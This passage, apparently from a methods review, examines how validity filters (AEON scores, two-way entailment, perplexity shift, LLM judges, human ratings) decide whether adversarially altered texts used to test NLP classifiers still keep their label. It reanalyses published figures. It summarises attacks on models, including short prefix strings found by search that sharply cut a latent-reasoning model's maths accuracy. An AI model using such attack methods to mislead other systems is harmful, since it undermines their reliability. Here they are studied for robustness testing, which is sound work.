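*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts a success only if people judge that the text has kept its meaning. Because people judge the successful attacks directly, the rate doesn't depend on any assumption about how often systems fail on invalid texts. It is stricter than necessary for tasks in which the meaning can change without changing the correct label, but annotators could judge the label instead.

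## Automatic filters in place of human checkers

Thorne and colleagues could correct their scores because people had read roughly 100 claims from each attack. Nobody can read every text in a run of several hundred thousand, or every candidate in a search that tries many changes to each text. Researchers therefore use validity filters, which automatically discard altered texts that seem unnatural or whose correct label seems to have changed. A filter may cause false alarms by accepting invalid texts, or hide genuine errors by rejecting valid ones.

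### Comparing the words around a change

Huang and colleagues designed AEON to filter texts in which a program has replaced a few words. Most of the words in such a text are the same as before, so a comparison of the whole texts gives a high similarity score even if the new word reverses the meaning. AEON therefore also compares the small stretches of text where the two versions differ:

1. A language model turns each word of both texts into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words.
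2. The program finds each changed word and takes a "patch" of five words, with the changed word in the middle.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between each patch and the matching patch of the original, and between the two whole texts.
4. It combines the results into one score:

Sim = 0.1 × (lowest patch similarity) + 0.2 × (average patch similarity) + 0.7 × (whole-text similarity)

Suppose a program replaces one word, and the similarity is 0.98 between the whole texts and 0.60 between the patches. The score is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.866. AEON requires at least 0.87 for sentiment analysis, so it would narrowly reject this text, even though the whole-text similarity alone would suggest almost no change.

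The neighbouring words help because a word's meaning depends on its context. In one example, an attack replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about leaving a phone plugged in after it is "100% charged". The two words are synonyms only when "charged" has its legal meaning.

The required score is 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for natural language inference and 0.91 for recognising duplicate questions. Huang and colleagues explain why it varies with the example of a person who watched a film "at home" in one version and "at cinema" in the other. Both versions have the same sentiment, but the second supports the hypothesis that the person went out for the film, while the first contradicts it.

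AEON's second score measures naturalness. The program hides each word of the new text in turn and asks a language model how probable that word is in the gap. The score is

Nat = 0.6 × (lowest probability) + 0.4 × (average probability)

and a text needs at least 0.21 to pass. The lowest probability has a large weight so that one badly chosen word can sink a long text. But an unexpected name can have a probability close to zero in a perfectly good sentence. The other words then have to bring the average above 0.52 for the text to pass.

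Huang and colleagues compared both scores with the human ratings from their user study. They measured how often a text people rated well scored higher than one they rated badly, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 63% to 84% for meaning across five datasets, but only 58% to 68% for naturalness.

When they kept only the texts that passed both thresholds, the share of false alarms among the reported errors fell from 44.0% to 26.2%. The 26.2% may be too low, because they appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same 500 texts. They do not report how many genuine errors the filter removed.

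A filter can also select training data, where a wrong label does more lasting harm. Huang and colleagues generated altered film reviews from a training set and added some of those that the model had misclassified, amounting to 5% to 25% of the set. They chose these either at random or by highest AEON score, then retrained BERT and measured its accuracy on ordinary reviews and its resistance to a word-replacement attack.

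Adding a small number of texts improved both measures, whether the texts were chosen at random or by AEON. Adding more randomly chosen texts soon made the model worse. At every size, the model trained on AEON's selection did better on both measures than the one trained on random texts. This test used one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a filter can be useful even if many of its individual decisions are wrong, because training needs only a better mixture of texts.

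### Entailment in both directions

Embeddings are poor at capturing some important differences. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) give the example that "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score although they are opposites.

A model trained for natural language inference is a more direct check. If two texts mean the same, each must entail the other. Let P(x ⇒ x′) be the probability, according to such a model, that the original text x entails the new text x′. The filter takes the weaker of the two directions:

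M(x, x′) = min(P(x ⇒ x′), P(x′ ⇒ x))

and accepts the new text if M is above a threshold.

This is a sensible test for a rule that promises to preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing. Many metamorphic relations promise only to preserve the label, and for those it is the wrong test. Suppose the original text is "The hotel has a large heated pool" and the question is whether the hotel has a pool:

| New text | Original entails new text | New text entails original | Answer still "yes" |
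|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large heated pool at the hotel. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hotel has a large heated pool. Its owner collects stamps. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hotel has a large pool. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The hotel has a large heated sauna. | No | No | No |

The first three changes are all valid, but a perfect two-way filter accepts only the first. It rejects the sentence about stamps because its information isn't in the original. It would reject almost every distractor for the same reason, since a distractor is by definition new information. A more accurate filter would therefore discard the tests it was supposed to check more reliably.

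Requiring only that the new text entail the original would allow the stamps, but it would also allow harmful insertions. For example, adding a last sentence to a bAbI story in which Sandra walks to the hallway leaves everything in the original story true but changes where she is now.

### How much less predictable the text has become

A third kind of filter looks for unnatural wording by using perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Let L(x) be the average of −log P over the words of x, where P is the probability that the model gives each word after seeing the ones before it. The perplexity is then PPL(x) = e^L(x). Unusual topics and rare names have a high perplexity however well someone writes about them, so the filter uses the change from the original:

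log(PPL(x′) / PPL(x)) = L(x′) − L(x)

With a limit of 0.3 on the log-perplexity shift, a text passes if its perplexity is at most about 35% higher than the original's, because e^0.3 ≈ 1.35.

Averaging makes the filter weaker on long texts. Suppose an awkward new word adds 6 to the total of −log P. This raises the average by 0.5 in a 12-word text, which the filter rejects, but by only 0.1 in a 60-word text, which passes. AEON's score avoids this problem by giving heavy weight to the least probable word.

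### The August 2026 study

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (August 2026) combines two-way entailment with the log-perplexity shift and checks both against human judgement. It tested small models trained to classify film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), news articles and software issue reports.

The method first finds the words that matter most to the model. Occlusion, which hides each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence falls, worked best for this. A larger language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then rewrites the sentence to weaken or remove the most important word, or to include a misleading word taken from texts that the smaller model had misclassified. For comparison, simpler programs deleted the important word or inserted misleading ones without rewriting the sentence.

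The success rate is the share of altered texts that change the model's prediction. When the program deleted words from film reviews, the success rate against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, was 17.57% before filtering and 1.71% after. When gpt-oss-20b rewrote the texts, the rate fell less, from 7.10% to 2.54%.

The paper concludes from the larger fall that many of the apparent successes were invalid. This is plausible, since deleting the most influential word of a film review often deletes the opinion. But we can't infer from the fall how many labels had changed. In a sample of word deletions from all the models and datasets, people judged that 73.7% had kept their label and only 43.5% read naturally. So some of the lost successes were probably clumsy sentences with the right label, and others may have been valid texts that the entailment filter wrongly rejected.

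The human validation shows how common such mistakes were. Crowdworkers looked at 383 pairs of original and altered texts and decided whether the label was the same and whether the new text was fluent. The comparison with the entailment filter covers 297 of these pairs:

| | People: label kept | People: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 179 | 10 |
| Filter rejected | 66 | 42 |

The paper labels the 66 as false positives and the 10 as false negatives, but the two columns appear to be swapped. It defines precision as the share of accepted texts that people consider valid and reports 94.7%. That matches 179 / (179 + 10), whereas the printed columns would give 179 / (179 + 66), or 73.1%.

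Before filtering, 245 of the 297 texts (82%) had kept their label. The filter raised that share to 94.7%. It rejected 42 of the 52 invalid texts, but it also rejected 66 of the 245 valid ones (27%), so most of the texts it rejected were valid.

The log-perplexity filter achieved less. By the same recalculation, it raised the share of fluent texts from 70% to 76% and caught only 29 of the 95 texts that people considered unnatural, but it rejected very few fluent ones.

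The filters rejected most insertions, as expected from the logic of two-way entailment. People judged that about 80% of the texts with inserted words had kept their label, but only 31% to 48% passed both filters, depending on the method of insertion. The paper doesn't give separate results for each filter for insertions, so awkward wording may account for some of the rejections.

### A threshold of 0.08

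The entailment filter rejected this many valid texts even though its threshold was low. A text passed if the model gave entailment a probability above 0.08 in both directions, while equal probabilities for the three possible labels would be about 0.33 each. The filter therefore rejected a text only when the model gave the other two labels a combined probability of at least 0.92 in one or both directions.

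The study chose this threshold without human labels. A program searched for the point at which raising the threshold would start to rapidly remove texts that changed the prediction, and found it between 0 and 0.1. This choice keeps many apparent failures, but that point does not necessarily separate valid texts from invalid ones.

One of the study's examples shows the risk. The original review says "It provides a fresh perspective", and the altered version says "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The paper presents this as a valid test, and its entailment score of 0.65 and log-perplexity shift of 0.25 pass both filters comfortably. But the original doesn't imply that anything was terrible, and a reader could easily label the altered version negative. If a classifier did the same, the test would count its reasonable answer as an error.

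A stricter threshold would reject this example, but it would also reject harmless ones. The paper's four example alterations score between 0.65 and 0.81, so none would reach the 0.85 that Alkaeed and colleagues required. One changes "The acting was superb" to "The acting was good" in a review that also calls the plot weak.

### From all texts to those that cause errors

The 94.7% precision comes from people's judgments of a sample drawn from all the altered texts. Precision is lower among the reported failures, which are the texts a tester cares about, because invalid texts are more common among those that changed the model's prediction.

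About 5% of the accepted texts were still invalid. By the calculation in the previous section, nearly half of the violations would then be false alarms if the model errs on 5% of valid texts. The error rates in this study were close to that. For example, the success rate after filtering averaged 3.70% for occlusion combined with rewriting by gpt-oss-20b. The true share of false alarms could be lower, since the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another and some of the ten "invalid" texts may have been valid, but the published precision isn't enough to determine this.

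AEON's result looks much worse partly because the two studies measured different populations. Huang and colleagues measured the share of faults remaining among reported errors (26.2%), while the August 2026 study measured the share among all accepted texts (5.3%). The filters and texts also differed, so these numbers don't show which filter is better. To measure the false alarm share directly, the August 2026 study would have needed human judgements on a sample of accepted texts that had changed a prediction.

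The same problem affects its main result, that explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods, where "verified" means that the text passed the filters. People rejected more of the simpler methods' texts than the filters did. Of the texts with a misleading word placed at the front, 47.8% passed the filters, but people judged only 23.9% both fluent and correctly labelled. The gap was smaller for texts in which gpt-oss-20b had weakened or removed a word, at 80.6% and 74.1%. The guided method's advantage may therefore be larger than 2.30 times, at least for altered texts in general.

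### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether the original and changed texts have the same meaning, or the same correct answer, instead of calculating a score. This is easy to set up for a new task, but testers can easily trust it too much. In CatAttack, GPT-4o had to criticise its own changes to maths problems, and many inconsistent problems still got through.

Alkaeed and colleagues used judges after an entailment check. They took 200 medical exam questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite each in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three entailment models then checked the 2,000 rewritten questions. A question passed if at least two of the models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, with little sign of contradiction.

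This left 1,776 questions. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and a medical model called MedLLaMA3, rejected 23 of them. A clinician who had not seen the judges' decisions rejected 15. The clinician then reviewed the judges' 23 rejections, confirmed 15 and reinstated 8. The judges therefore seem to have caught every question that the clinician objected to and rejected 8 others unnecessarily.

The clinician approved 99% of the questions that had passed the entailment filter. That is a strong result for the finished test set but weak evidence that the filter was useful, because Alkaeed and colleagues report no human review of the 224 questions it rejected. Some of those may also have been sound, since GPT-4o-mini had instructions not to change any clinical fact and to leave a question alone if it could not rewrite it safely. If 99% of them were sound, the filter removed 224 questions for almost no benefit.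 Reading even 50 of them would have given a rough estimate of how many were sound. The choice of 0.85 doesn't show that either, because it was based on agreement with the two judges.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM service that applies any of 68 small changes to a text, such as typing errors, extra spaces or a more formal style. Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs of texts and rated the meaning as the same in 67% of cases, on average, for changes intended to preserve it, and in 15% for changes that were not, such as hidden instructions.

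To check whether the judge was approving texts just because they looked alike, Tran also measured edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The judge approved many texts whose wording had changed considerably, so similar wording can't explain all its approvals, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

At least one approval looks doubtful. The original question begins "What is the capital of France" and the altered one begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the start of each text, but it is hard to think of an ending that would make them the same question. The 15% figure is a useful control, though hidden instructions are a much cruder change than a slightly wrong paraphrase. Tran acknowledges that the experiment used only six source texts.

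The judge was stricter about additions. It often marked the meaning as changed when the program put an emotional plea before a question, even though the correct answer was the same. A judge instructed to compare meanings has the same limitation as two-way entailment.

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked their judge the more suitable question. They tested models that carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. Using a search, they found short strings that made these models fail when placed before a maths problem. Three-token strings reduced the accuracy of one model, CODI, on GSM8K from 56.0% to 7.8%.

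Chen and colleagues then asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, whether each string could change the answer to its problem. It flagged 4 of the 596 three-token strings for GSM8K, and at most about 2% for any model and dataset. It flagged none of the five-token strings. Many of the strings contained numbers, which could occasionally be read as part of a problem's first words. But strings that changed the answer could explain CODI's collapse only if Qwen had missed almost all of them.

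The flagged shares alone can't rule this out, because a judge that always answered "no" would also have flagged nothing. The paper reports no human check and no control. Mixing in strings that clearly change the answer, such as "Double every number", would have shown whether the judge could recognise one.

### Rating a sample for each rule

People can check a sample of the altered texts instead of reading every one. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) tests embedding models and uses a language model to alter the texts in eight ways, including paraphrasing, summarising and translating. For each type of alteration, three people rated 100 altered texts from 1 to 5, once for fluency and once for whether the language model had made the intended change and kept the meaning. Frank and Afli kept a type of alteration if its average rating was at least 3 on both scales,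 and all eight passed.

They paid crowdworkers at least $24 an hour and estimated that a person needs about 30 seconds to rate one text on both scales. At that rate, 300 assessments take two and a half hours and cost about $60. A tester can then apply the rule to any number of similar texts without paying again.

An average rating is a poor measure for metamorphic testing, however. If 75% of a rule's texts were perfect (5) and 25% were invalid (1), the average would be 4.0 and the rule would pass easily. Counting the texts whose label has changed would be more informative, but a sample of 100 is still too small to detect the low rates of invalid texts that matter for strong models.

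Frank and Afli also recognised that good ratings are only indirect evidence about labels. In a smaller study, people rated how similar two sentences were, from 0 to 5, before and after a program had altered both. The average for paraphrasing fell only from 2.36 to 2.28. Ratings of individual pairs typically changed by 0.65, and 12% of the pairs changed by more than one point. Not all of that change is damage, since the same people's ratings of the unaltered pairs differed from the official labels by 0.79.

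Model judges had earlier rated the same rules on a different set of texts. For the language model that Frank and Afli chose to make the changes, the judges gave higher average scores than people did to every rule except style change. The gap was largest for texts that the model had expanded and then summarised, which scored 4.55 with the judges and 3.83 with people, the lowest human score for any rule. So a judge's average can't simply replace the human one, although the difference between the two sets of texts may explain part of the gap.

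Without precautions, a tester who pays for human ratings may get a language model's judgments instead. Frank and Afli noticed signs that some crowdworkers had used language models to do the work, despite having confirmed that they would not. Where possible, they recruited people whose reliability they could assess themselves.

### When the filter shares the model's mistakes

Almost all of these filters are language models, so they may share the weaknesses of the model they help to test. This seems to make the procedure circular, and how much harm that does depends on the kind of mistake the models share.

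Suppose a change reverses the sentiment of a review and the filter misses it. If the tested model also misses the reversal, it keeps its old answer, which is now wrong, but the relation holds and the test records no error. A false alarm occurs only if the tested model detects the reversal and changes its answer. False alarms therefore come mainly from mistakes that the filter makes and the tested model doesn't.

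A filter may also reject a harmless change because it wrongly classifies it as a change of meaning. A tested model with the same weakness would wrongly change its answer, but the test would miss this error because the filter had already discarded the text. For example, the word "not" probably misled the models in Naik and colleagues' tests, and an entailment filter with the same weakness would reject the texts that exposed it.

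A filter can make the measured failure rate much too low if it tends to reject the texts that the model gets wrong. For example, a model might get 50 of 1,000 valid texts wrong. A filter that rejects 27% of valid texts, as in the August 2026 study, would leave 730. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model still errs on about 5% of the remaining texts. If the filter instead rejects 40 of the 50 texts that the model gets wrong, only 10 errors remain among the 730, and the failure rate appears to be 1.4%.

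In both cases, shared mistakes hide errors. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a low failure rate, but a weak reason to dismiss failures that a filtered test has found. The filter will also hide more failures from a model that resembles it than from one that doesn't, so the similar model may rank higher.

Frank and Afli's data offer weak evidence that models overlook faults in their own writing. Five models each altered texts, then rated the texts altered by all five. Four of the models rated texts from the fifth, Olmo 3, 0.53 to 0.63 points below the average of the other texts. Olmo 3 also rated its own texts lowest, but by only 0.25 points. This evidence concerns the judge's relation to the model that wrote the text, not to the model under test, but it is a reason to use different models for writing and checking.

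A filter that checks whether the label still holds would prevent many needless rejections of distractors, but its task would be closer to the one being tested. To decide whether an added sentence changes the answer to a maths problem, a judge may have to solve the problem, and it could then make the same errors as the model under test. The two tasks overlap less when the added sentence is easy to recognise as irrelevant, such as a sentence about cats in a problem about trains.

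A tester can measure shared mistakes with a modest amount of human work. People would label a sample of altered texts before filtering. Among the valid texts, the tester would then compare the filter's rejection rate for those the tested model gets right with its rejection rate for those the model gets wrong. A higher rate for the second group would mean that the filter was hiding genuine errors. The August 2026 study acknowledges that its models may have correlated biases and has human labels for both accepted and rejected texts, but it doesn't report this comparison.
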